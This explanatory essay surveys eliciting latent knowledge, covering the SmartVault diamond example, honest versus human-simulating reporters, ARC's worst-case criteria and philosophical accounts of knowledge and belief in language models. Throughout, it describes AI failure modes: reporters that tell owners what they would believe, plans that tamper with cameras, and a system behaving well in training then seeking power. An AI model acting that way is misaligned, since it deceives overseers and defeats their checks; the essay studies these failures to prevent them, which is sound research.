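# What a solution to eliciting latent knowledge must guarantee

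## What problem is a solution meant to solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report honestly what it knows, including things that no human can check. "Latent" means that the information is in the model's internal computation but may not appear in its outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, named the problem and introduced its standard example.

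*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it gives the model's own best guess about them, so a model with a mistaken belief can still report it honestly. The paper also describes a simple case in which a machine knows more than the person questioning it. A drone streams its camera footage and laser range measurements to an operator. The operator receives everything the drone receives but cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone may have a far better estimate of an object's shape and distance. The operator would understand that estimate if the drone reported it, but has no independent way of arriving at it.

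### The guarded diamond

The standard example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so the owner has an AI system operate it.

The core of that system is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show. It takes the footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure runs the predictor on many possible action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video looks best. People decide what counts as "best" by rating predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings so that the search can apply them to every plan it considers. Real systems would search more cleverly, but here we can imagine the computer trying every plan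 in turn.

This design is attractive because people can judge a plan's result without understanding the plan. Some plans are as simple as shutting a door, but others involve so many devices working together that no human could say what they do. Those complex plans may be the only ones that stop a very capable thief.

The weakness has the same source, because the diamond affects the rating only through the video. A plan that ends with a picture of a diamond on its pedestal therefore scores well whether or not the diamond is there. In the retelling in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. This is tampering, which here means any event that makes the sensors show something other than what is happening. The AI system may have foreseen the photograph and could perhaps have prevented it. But the search selects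 for good-looking footage, and covering a lens can produce that more reliably than fighting off a robber.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies existing planners that generate a video for each candidate action of a robot arm and choose the action whose video comes out best. In the failures it documents, the model produces a sharp, convincing video of the arm reaching its target, but the real arm misses. A better model would help there because the prediction was wrong. The SmartVault failure is different because the model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond. Improving the predictor would not remove that failure, and may make it easier for the search to find plans that fool the camera.

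Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, perhaps watching one another, but they choose not to rely on this. Whether a set of sensors is enough depends on how sophisticated the plans are, so a set that works today may fail against a stronger search. Even a guard who walks into the vault and writes a report is just another sensor, since a sufficiently capable system could incapacitate the guard and write the report itself. They also object that the owner would have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from its own security system.

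*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes asking the model instead. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" about each predicted future and get an honest answer, a "no" would be enough reason to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the tampering worked.

### Reading the predictor's state

There is reason to think the answer is available. Once a thief covers the lens, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room. A predictor that correctly forecasts this footage across many complicated plans must somehow take into account that the lens is covered.

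To make this concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of circles, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether the diamond is on its pedestal or whether someone has covered the lens. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. What the camera shows, for instance, depends on both the diamond and the lens. For each node, the net gives the probability of every possible value, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the nodes one has observed and calculating the probabilities for the rest. It works against the arrows as well as along them, so footage of an empty pedestal raises the probability of a theft.

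The predictor takes the footage so far and the proposed actions as given. It computes probabilities for all the remaining nodes together and uses them to predict the future footage. The values it computes along the way are its latent state. If it predicts that the footage will show a diamond because a robber will have covered the lens, those values must reflect the covered lens somewhere.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, and they expect trained models to mix many kinds of reasoning, including shortcuts. They defend the simplification on the grounds that they want a method that works however training shapes the predictor, and such a method must therefore work on a predictor this simple. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honest answers easier to get. The simplification is therefore reasonable for showing that a method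 can fail, but much less so as grounds for confidence that a method works.

The reporter is the part that answers questions. In the original proposal, it is a second output branch on the predictor's network. The first branch produces video from the latent state, which is the predictor's computation of what is going on. The reporter receives the same latent state along with a question, and returns an answer about the world. Something close to this already exists for language models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's internal activations as input and answer plain-English questions about them. These models could sometimes name a secret word that the other model had been trained never to state.

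### Two reporters that pass the same test

The obvious first approach is to train the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault, using plans that people can follow from start to finish. People answer questions about what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The weak AI may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, as long as it is clumsy enough that everyone notices. The hope is that the reporter will go on answering honestly about plans that nobody can follow. This is reasonable because the predictor already models the situation, and translating that model into human terms may be the most natural way to answer.

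It is not the only way, however. Suppose the person asking the questions also reasons with a Bayes net, but one with different nodes. The person has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for each point in space, recording what is at that point.

One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond, sets the person's node to the option that covers that location, and answers from that node. It honestly reports what the predictor represents as happening, so its answer will be false if the predictor has misjudged the situation.

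Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes the footage so far, the actions, and the predicted footage from the predictor. It feeds these into a copy of the person's Bayes net and answers with whatever the person would conclude after seeing them. It does not use anything else the predictor has computed about the room.

An invented example with numbers shows how the two compare. Let *d* be the probability, in the predictor's latent state, that the diamond is on its pedestal at the end of an episode, and let *f* be the probability that a faked video has replaced the real camera feed. A faked feed always shows the diamond, and a real feed shows it only if it is there. If the two events are independent once the plan is fixed, the probability that the camera will show a diamond is

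*v* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *d*.

Here are three kinds of episode. In the safe episode, the vault bolts its door and the robber leaves without the diamond. In the open theft, the robber takes the diamond in full view of the camera. In the hidden theft, a recording of the untouched room replaces the live feed before the robber takes the diamond.

The person in this example can learn nothing from the plans themselves. Before watching the video, they think there is a 50% chance that the diamond will stay and a 1% chance that the feed is fake. If the video shows the diamond, the probability that it stayed rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.99. If the video shows an empty pedestal, the probability falls to zero, because that can happen only when the feed is real and the diamond is gone. Each reporter answers "yes" to the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" when the probability it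 relies on is above one half.

| Episode | *d* (diamond there) | *f* (feed faked) | *v* (camera shows diamond) | Person's estimate after the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | No | No |
| Hidden theft | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.99 | No | Yes |

Suppose that the training set holds 6,000 safe episodes and 4,000 open thefts, that the likelier outcome occurs each time, and that people label every episode correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator then both get all 10,000 answers right. Training reduces errors, and neither reporter makes any, so which one it produces will depend on incidental features of the network and the training procedure. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious way to tell in advance which it will be. More data of the same two kinds would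 not help. As Astral Codex Ten points out, even a million cases of a safe diamond and an approving human cannot distinguish "the diamond is safe" from "humans think the diamond is safe".

The two reporters give different answers about the hidden theft, which is also the plan the search ranks highest, at 0.9901 against 0.98 for bolting the door. With the direct translator, the owner hears that the diamond will be gone, rejects the plan and bolts the door. If the reporter is the human simulator instead, the owner hears that all is well. The vault then carries out the theft, as it would have with no reporter, but the owner now has an extra reason to feel safe.

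Labelling mistakes make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. If the training set includes a single hidden theft and the person labelling it is deceived by the video, the human simulator scores 10,001 out of 10,001 and the direct translator gets one wrong. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they see several plausible ways to reduce them and because the two reporters still tie when there are none. Friedl and colleagues, who prove that correct feedback alone does not guarantee an honest model, find the same ambiguity in a different setting. A model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. It may learn to predict correctness or to predict the engineer's verdict, and only code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice would reveal which. Staging a few convincing hidden thefts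 and labelling them truthfully is not enough to solve the problem. That would rule out a reporter that simulates a naive onlooker, but one that simulates a better-informed person could also fit the new labels.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the three kinds of episode into programs researchers can run. The vault is a list in a short Python program whose later lines may remove the diamond. In place of the camera, three checks measure the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In a "real positive" the diamond is there and every check passes. In a "negative" it is gone and the checks fail. In a "fake positive" it is gone but every check still passes, for example because the program has left behind a rock as hard as a diamond and rewritten the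 code behind the other two checks. The dataset has 5,000 programs with trustworthy labels, none of which contain tampering, and another 20,000 without reliable labels, a tenth of which are fake positives.

In that benchmark, the researchers have the true answers for the fake positives and can use them to grade a method. The owner of a real SmartVault does not. The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in cases the owner cannot check. Accuracy on checkable cases therefore cannot distinguish the two reporters, which leaves open what property would.

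## What conditions did the original statement set?

In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues list what a solution has to achieve. They start from a model that somebody could train without any concern for honesty, which they call the unaligned benchmark. In the SmartVault example, this is the predictor on its own. Anyone who proposes a solution has to explain how to train a modified model that takes the same inputs, produces the same outputs, and can then answer a question in ordinary language.

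Call the benchmark *M* and the modified model *M*⁺, both after training. Training works by reducing a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it does its task. Write *L*(*M*) for the benchmark's loss. The modified model succeeds if:

1. *M*⁺ runs in about the same time as *M*.
2. When nobody asks it a question, *L*(*M*⁺) is about the same as *L*(*M*).
3. When somebody does ask a question, *M*⁺ never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

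There is also a limit on the cost of getting there: training *M*⁺ must take about as much computation as training *M*.

### What the conditions exclude

The limit on running time matters because the reporter has to run on every plan the vault evaluates. If the predictor takes one second per plan, a search through 10,000 plans takes just under three hours. Having experts and AI assistants debate each plan for an hour might give excellent answers, but it would take 10,000 hours, or almost fourteen months. The reporter may still be enormous if the predictor is too, as long as it adds proportionally little running time.

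The condition on loss rules out a model that is easy to question because it represents less of the world. If a designer forced the predictor to reason with the same nodes as the owner, there would be nothing to translate, but the predictor would forecast badly whenever a plan depended on something the owner didn't understand.

Christiano and colleagues call a solution competitive if it needs only a little more computation than training the benchmark. They worry that if powerful systems with incomprehensible plans work well, somebody will deploy them despite the risks. A safe version that needs about the same amount of computation removes much of the incentive to do so. The limit on computation excludes an otherwise attractive approach, in which AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned, so that people can label even the most obscure tampering correctly. Training finds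 whatever predicts well, and explaining it in terms people understand may take far more work. For example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does could need much more computation to train than one that only predicts the folded shape. Even without the limit, the approach might fail, since people and their assistants might never work out everything the predictor had learned.

The third condition excludes the human simulator, which answers "yes" in the hidden theft case. It also excludes a reporter that says "I can't tell" to everything, since the model knows in that case that "no" is a better answer. The condition allows honest mistakes, and it doesn't require the model to volunteer anything, so an owner who asks the wrong question may never hear about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues offer informal criteria for what "knows" means but no definition, because the methods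 they examine fail even in cases where there is little doubt that the model knew better.

### The builder and the breaker

The conditions must hold in the worst case, however training shapes the predictor. No experiment could cover every possible predictor, so Christiano and colleagues test proposals on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker.

The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people label the data. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the method could produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail or argue that the story is inconsistent. If that argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case. Otherwise the method fails and the builder needs a new one.

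In one round of this game, the builder trains the reporter on easy questions, and the human simulator defeats this strategy. In the next round, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer makes mistakes in training, so training should favour the direct translator. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it will miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder would like to teach people the missing physics, but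 may not be able to within the limit on training resources.

A breaker's case must be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. The breaker must clearly show that the model understood the question, knew the right answer, and still gave a plainly wrong one. Christiano and colleagues exclude contrived cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". They think ordinary methods for keeping a trained model simple would prevent these.

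The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new methods in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Several proposals contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to the center, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

A method survives the game if people try hard to think of a counterexample and can't. That doesn't prove the method works, but Christiano and colleagues would then consider it ready for testing in practice.

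### Is the worst case too strict?

A method loses this game if it fails for even one predictor in a thousand. One contest participant objected to this standard in a review posted under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster, and also asked what the center would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

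Christiano and colleagues study the worst case mainly because they fear a sudden failure. A method that relies on people outwitting an AI system might work until the system overtakes them in some important area, then fail with little warning and no time to develop another. They also expect worst-case research to be faster, because people can try many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Finally, the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the failures they had in mind, though this reason has less force now that researchers can test far more capable models.

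The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for making pessimistic assumptions, and two of them apply differently to different parts of the SmartVault. One is that something may be searching for your weak points, in which case it isn't enough for them to be rare. The other is that most of the available options may happen to be bad, in which case the risk depends on how common the bad ones are. The essay puts training in the second group, because training isn't a search for harmful models. If half the models it might produce were safe, there would be about a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

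By that reasoning, a builder shouldn't have to show that no training run could ever produce a human simulator. Making that outcome very unlikely would be worthwhile. The search over plans is different because it picks whatever scores best. If a few rare plans can fool the reporter, a strong enough search will tend to find them. So it makes sense to ask for something close to a worst-case guarantee about the plans a reporter can handle, and to accept a probabilistic guarantee about which reporter training produces.

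Another defence of worst-case analysis doesn't depend on an adversary. Cryptographers design codes as if an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't think this is usually true, because a code that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one. This defence holds only if the pessimistic assumptions don't make the problem impossible, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. At those odds, a worst-case solution is a reasonable target for research but a poor minimum standard for methods that people need in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues don't treat it as a minimum standard, and they expect that a best guess at a practical method would combine many of the ideas that failed in the worst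 case.

### Questions about how things came to look as they do

The worst-case demand applies to every predictor, but only for some questions. Christiano and colleagues consider only narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what is going on. The Alignment Research Center kept this limit for its prizes, asking only for honest answers to "straightforward" questions.

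They most want to learn the causal history of an observation, the chain of events that produced it. If a predicted future looks good on camera, people will assume that the humans in it are safe and well and that working cameras recorded them. But the footage might not come from the cameras, or the cameras might be pointing at a film. The people on screen might be robots, actors trained to look happy, or even the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their brain cells. In each of these scenarios, the footage looks normal only because somebody deliberately made it look that way.

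Above all, a solution must distinguish the expected history from all of these alternatives. It doesn't have to describe what happened instead. If the truth involves technology the owner has never heard of, the model's answer may be that the result came about by chance, or for reasons beyond the owner's understanding, but it must not be that the ordinary explanation is correct.

Suppose the predictor represents the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no notion of a lasting object. The owner asks whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the model should say yes, because "it's the same chair" is how a person explains why it looks the same. If somebody has swapped it for a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say the chair has been there the whole time, and it would also be wrong if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time.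 People can argue about whether the result is still the same chair, but Christiano and colleagues avoid that argument by asking why the chair looks the same.

In another case, the people asking the questions believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the model knows about viruses. Suppose ten guests at a party catch flu. The model should say that miasma was present, because the pattern of illness that people explain with that word has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the model should not blame miasma, even though the pattern would look the same. The model doesn't have to teach anyone about germs. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a failure here as a serious counterexample, since miasma is too vague a concept to give clear answers. It is harder to decide what a model should say when people lack the right concept altogether.

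Finally, suppose somebody asks an AI system to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It may be impossible to say whether the resulting arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, and narrow elicitation doesn't require an answer. The object's origin is much clearer. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from an earlier plant's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI system did anything unusual. The manufactured object has no such history, and the model must not report that it does.

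The requirement is weaker where people have no explanation of their own. Suppose a tiny machine in Bob's brain determines what he says. If Alice asks him for the capital of France and he says "Paris", the model would be wrong to report that he answered from what he learned at school. If she asks for a random number and he says "seven", the model may call the choice random, because nobody expected a better explanation. This is a serious gap, because someone could use such choices to influence Bob without setting off an alarm.

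### Would narrow answers keep people safe?

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. On their view, AI systems only need to keep people safe, and keep their options open, while people work out for themselves what a good future would be.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketches a way to turn this into a goal for an AI system. I consider the versions of myself that might exist tomorrow, under each action the system could take, and choose the one whose judgement I would most trust. In one future, for example, the system locks the door and I eat dinner, and in another it leaves the door open and I go hungry. I can compare the two by asking ordinary questions, and honest answers assure me that these future selves really are as they appear. The version I choose then picks a successor in the same way, and this continues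 through a long series. The system takes the action that the last person in the series would prefer. It doesn't have to predict that person's opinions in detail, since almost anyone would want to have stayed safe and kept some influence over the future.

The argument assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe while the system gathers resources for them, and that people are reasonable enough for a long series of their choices to lead somewhere good. Christiano and colleagues admit that it might not, but they think people face much the same risk without AI, since their choices already affect who they become.

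"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also concedes that narrow elicitation wouldn't detect subtle manipulation. In its example, a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looked wrong at any point, so the viewer's questions would have turned up nothing. A narrow solution can't distinguish ordinary chance from a clever plan that works for reasons the viewer doesn't understand.

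The proposed remedy relies on manipulation being rare. Suppose I might have seen any of a thousand advertisements that all look equally harmless to me today, and only one of them would lead me to devote my life to paperclips. I can then side with the 999 versions of myself who think paperclips are a waste of a life. I don't have to know how the manipulation worked, or even that there was any.

To use this remedy against an adversary, people would have to ask the model what would have happened if the adversary had acted differently, which Christiano and colleagues say may go beyond ELK. Averaging can also give the wrong answer. If people slowly lost their minds in every kind of atmosphere except the normal one, most possible futures would end in madness, and the sane conclusion would look like the outlier. Christiano and colleagues would deal with this by giving more weight to the conditions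 that humans are adapted to. That is reasonable, but the system would then need good judgement about which changes are dangerous, as well as honest answers. They call the approach their current best guess. It justifies studying the narrow problem first, but it doesn't establish that a narrow solution would be safe to rely on.

One contributor to *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the Alignment Research Center's plans, describes ELK as one component of good human feedback. A more ambitious version might count a fact as reported only once a person had correctly understood it. The narrower version, without that requirement, is easier to achieve but leaves more problems for other methods to solve, including the whole problem of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues also accept that a system trained on perfectly informed feedback might still behave well during training and then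 seek power once deployed.

### When the planner knows more than the predictor

Critics have also raised a difficulty about facts that the predictor no longer tracks. Suppose a plan takes over every sensor and feeds in the readings that would have appeared if nothing had happened, and nothing later in the plan undoes this. The predictor can then forecast the footage perfectly without tracking the real diamond. To save computation, it might reuse the part of its model that represented the real diamond to represent the fake one. A direct translator that reads this part will report that the diamond is in the vault, whatever has happened to the real one.

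The owner could ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor should still represent that, because its shortcut works only if the fake feed continues. But suppose the plan builds a second AI system that is cleverer than the predictor. The predictor can foresee that the footage will look normal but not what the second system will do, just as a chess novice can predict that a grandmaster will win but not which moves the grandmaster will play. The owner would then have to ask whether the plan builds anything that *could* tamper with the sensors, and other plans might call for more questions. A question about causal history would cover both plans in principle, since in neither case does the footage look normal for the ordinary reason. But a predictor that takes such shortcuts may not represent the reason in a form that a reporter could read.

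In reply, a defender of ELK pointed out that the guarantee covers only what the model knows. If the model doesn't know where the diamond is, its answer may be wrong, but it also can't use that knowledge to betray anyone. The critics answered that the planner, the system that chooses the plans, may be separate from the predictor and may know things the predictor doesn't. The defender agreed that this would be a serious weakness, because a planner knows how and why it chose its actions, while the predictor sees only the actions. Plagiarism, similarly, is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text alone.

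The defender proposed making the predictor, the planner and the reporter small branches of a single network that does most of its computation in shared layers. Designers could also feed the planner's internal activations to the reporter. The critics accepted that their examples wouldn't apply to such a system, but noted that the original statement doesn't require one. Any claim of safety would therefore have to include access to the planner as a further condition.

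That condition gives the owner less protection in the simplest form of the SmartVault, where the search tries every plan. Such a search doesn't represent why a plan scores well, so it has no hidden knowledge for a reporter to read. It could choose a plan that loses the diamond without any part of the system representing the loss, and the owner would be protected only by having asked about the sensors as well as the diamond.

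## When does a model count as knowing something?

A solution to ELK must stop a model from giving an answer when it knows a better one, so somebody has to judge what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues judge this informally, using seven features of a case that together strongly suggest that the model knew a better answer than the one it gave.

In the hidden theft, for example, a recording replaces the camera feed. If the owner asks whether the video is live, the right answer is "no", but the human simulator answers "yes" because a person who sees the diamond on screen would put the chance of a fake at only about 2%.

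1. The question is plainly about something in the world, here and in the training examples. Either the feed is live or it isn't.
2. The two answers are far apart, as "yes" and "no" are. If the answers were estimates of a quantity, the gap between them would have to be large compared with the uncertainty.
3. The thing in question has visible effects that people roughly understand. They know that a recording won't show somebody who has just walked into the room.
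4. The model understands how people talk about it. It can predict what they would say about a recording, and it answers correctly when a fake is clumsy enough for them to notice.
5. The thing matters to the model's loss, since the best forecast of the footage depends on whether the feed is live.
6. Some part of the model's computation reliably goes with the thing in question, and this lowers the loss. In the example, that part is *f*, the probability of a faked feed. A predictor without it would give the diamond a 1% chance of appearing on screen instead of 99%.
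7. On this particular input, the model's output does much better in the real world than it would if the answer it gave were true, and the same part of the computation explains why.

The last feature matters most, because a model could have the other six and still miss this fake. Suppose the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what the camera then showed. The predictor gave the diamond a probability of 0.9901 and the diamond appeared, so the loss is about 0.01. If the human simulator's answer were true, the feed would be live, and the camera would show an empty pedestal after the robber took the diamond. The predictor gave that outcome a probability of 0.0099, so the same forecast would have a loss of about 4.6. The forecast was good only because the feed was fake, which is strong evidence that the predictor had taken the fake into account.

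The comparison is much less useful when the owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal than when the owner asks how the footage came about. The human simulator again says "yes". If the diamond were there, the camera would show a diamond whether or not the feed was live, and the loss would still be about 0.01. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the predictor knew the diamond was gone, even though its latent state assigns a 1% chance to the diamond being there. Christiano and colleagues don't treat the seven features as necessary for knowledge, so the predictor may still have known.

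### Tracking the truth

Philosophers have also used what would have happened to define knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, holds that a person knows a proposition *p* if:

1. *p* is true;
2. the person believes *p*;
3. if *p* were not true, the person would not believe it (sensitivity);
4. if *p* were true, the person would believe it (adherence).

A belief that meets the last two conditions "tracks" the truth. Sensitivity excludes lucky guesses. Suppose you have good evidence that a colleague in your office owns a Ford. He doesn't, but a stranger in the office does. Your belief that somebody in the office owns a Ford is true and well supported, but you would have held it even if the stranger had owned no car.

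Adherence excludes a different kind of luck. Newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed, and then all of them falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick says this person doesn't know that the dictator is dead, because they would have believed the denials if they had heard them.

Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, argues that a solution to ELK may need a definition of knowledge and tries this one. A row of dominoes poses a problem for it. The predictor sees somebody push the first domino and knows that nothing will interfere, so it knows that the last one will fall. To test sensitivity, we ask what the predictor would believe if the last domino stayed up. On a causal reading of "would", we imagine holding up that domino and leaving everything before it unchanged. The predictor has still seen the push, so it still expects the domino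 to fall. By this test, it never knew that the domino would fall, and the same reasoning would deny it knowledge of almost anything it forecasts.

Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, finds the same difficulty with somebody who sees lightning and expects thunder. The belief is sensitive only if we imagine the thunder missing because there was no lightning. Barrington concludes that Nozick must let us imagine a different past in this way, but also shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose an official orders a bombing that kills everyone in a country, and concludes that a friend there, Frank, is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could have survived by standing on their head in tin foil, humming the birthday song with a mouthful of tomato juice. A world in which Frank did this is closer to ours than one in which everyone survived. The official would still think Frank was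 dead in that world, so the belief isn't sensitive, although it looks like ordinary knowledge.

Comparing losses avoids the domino problem because it keeps the forecast fixed and changes only the world. If somebody held up the last domino, a forecast that it would fall would have a high loss. The predictor therefore passes, whether or not its expectation would have changed.

### Replacing "would" with probability

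Demski keeps the tracking account but reads "would" as a conditional probability. We look at all the cases where the last domino stays up and ask how often the predictor expects it to fall. In most of those cases nobody pushed the first domino, so the predictor rarely expects the last one to fall.

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush had already restated tracking in this way. Write *b*(*p*) for "the person believes *p*". As Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of her book of that name, sets out, she replaces sensitivity and adherence with

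*P*(not *b*(*p*) | not *p*) > 0.95 and *P*(*b*(*p*) | *p*) > 0.95.

Roush, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival*, argues that such a belief is worth more than one that merely happens to be true, because the person who holds it is more likely to stay right as circumstances change. Arló-Costa objects that conditional probabilities follow different logical rules from Nozick's conditionals, so the new definition describes something different from what Nozick defined. He also complains that Roush never specifies whose probabilities they are.

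For ELK, Demski reduces the account of knowledge to a strong correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. We can't directly check whether the statement is true, and finding out what the predictor believes is the original problem. Demski points out that a strong correlation would be enough to trust the reporter only if it held after deployment as well as in training.

High average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter. In the earlier example, the human simulator answered correctly in 6,000 safe episodes and 4,000 open thefts. If we add 210 hidden thefts and it gets every one wrong, it still answers "no" in 4,000 of the 4,210 cases where the diamond is gone. That is just over 95%, so it would meet both of Roush's thresholds. A search for plans that produce good-looking footage would then favour plans like those behind the 210 hidden thefts.

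Demski also answers the question of whose probabilities to use. They are the probabilities people would assign if they had unlimited time to think about everything the predictor computed on a given input. If these people could find good reasons to trust some other reporter more, they would already have taken its advice into account. Demski admits that this is a bit absurd, since people would have to do the very thing they wanted a method for. Ideal thinkers might also work out consequences that the predictor never did, and would then report more than it knew. The proposal is more useful as a target for other methods than as a method itself.

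### What would count as a belief?

Knowledge requires more than correlation. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. Nozick's account also requires a belief, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for finding one inside a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for something that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations.

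The accuracy standard requires a probe to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. A probe that picked up how often people repeat a claim would fail, because it would mark popular myths as true. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for true beliefs rather than merely reasonable ones because true beliefs would help explain why the model performs so well, and because reasonable beliefs are harder to test for. But researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where a probe for "true and easy to check online" would do as well as a probe for "true".

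Coherence requires a probe's answers to fit together. If a probe reports that the model believes "Paris is in France", it should also report that the model rejects "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the result. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, trained only to be accurate, failed this standard. The original test sentences contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added some in earlier experiments, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A probe can also be coherent without tracking the truth, for instance if it tracks what is true in some imaginary world.

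A uniform probe works the same way across subjects. A probe fails this test if it reads beliefs about cities but not about numbers, or if its reading has to be reversed when the subject changes. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence of this problem in statements about cities, where the direction in activation space that separated true from false differed between positive and negative statements. ELK depends heavily on uniformity because people can train a probe only where they know the answers, but want to use it where they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that better tools might find a common pattern that today's probes miss.

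Use requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. A probe would fail this requirement if it found information that the model had computed but didn't use. To test for use, researchers can alter the representation and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Suppose somebody asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. The test is harder when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, because accurate beliefs help a model deceive people as much as they help it answer honestly.

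All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that even people aren't perfectly coherent. The standards don't automatically exclude a human simulator. Suppose a model has one representation of what is true and another of what the owner would believe. Both are accurate on settled questions, where they agree. Both are coherent if the owner is consistent, and both may work across many subjects. The use standard has the best chance of separating them, because a predictor needs to represent the tampering to forecast the footage. But if the footage shows people acting on their beliefs, the predictor will use its representation of those beliefs too.

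### Do models have beliefs at all?

Some researchers deny that language models believe anything. Shanahan argues that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts what comes next in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and we track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. They also accept that current models may have nothing that meets their standards for belief, and they don't think it would be very useful to say that such models have beliefs.

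Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers several further objections. One is that only a system with a mind can have propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or supposing that something is the case, or wanting it to be. Chalmers answers by defining a broader class of "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. Generalized attitudes are enough for the SmartVault's owner, who needs to know whether the predictor represents the feed as fake, not whether it is conscious.

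Another objection is that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers points out that people also get many things wrong. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it may have no stable belief. Chalmers compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. A reporter has no single honest answer in such a case. Others say that language models can't have beliefs because they don't value truth. But later training often rewards true answers, and Chalmers adds that even predicting the next word well may require mostly true beliefs.

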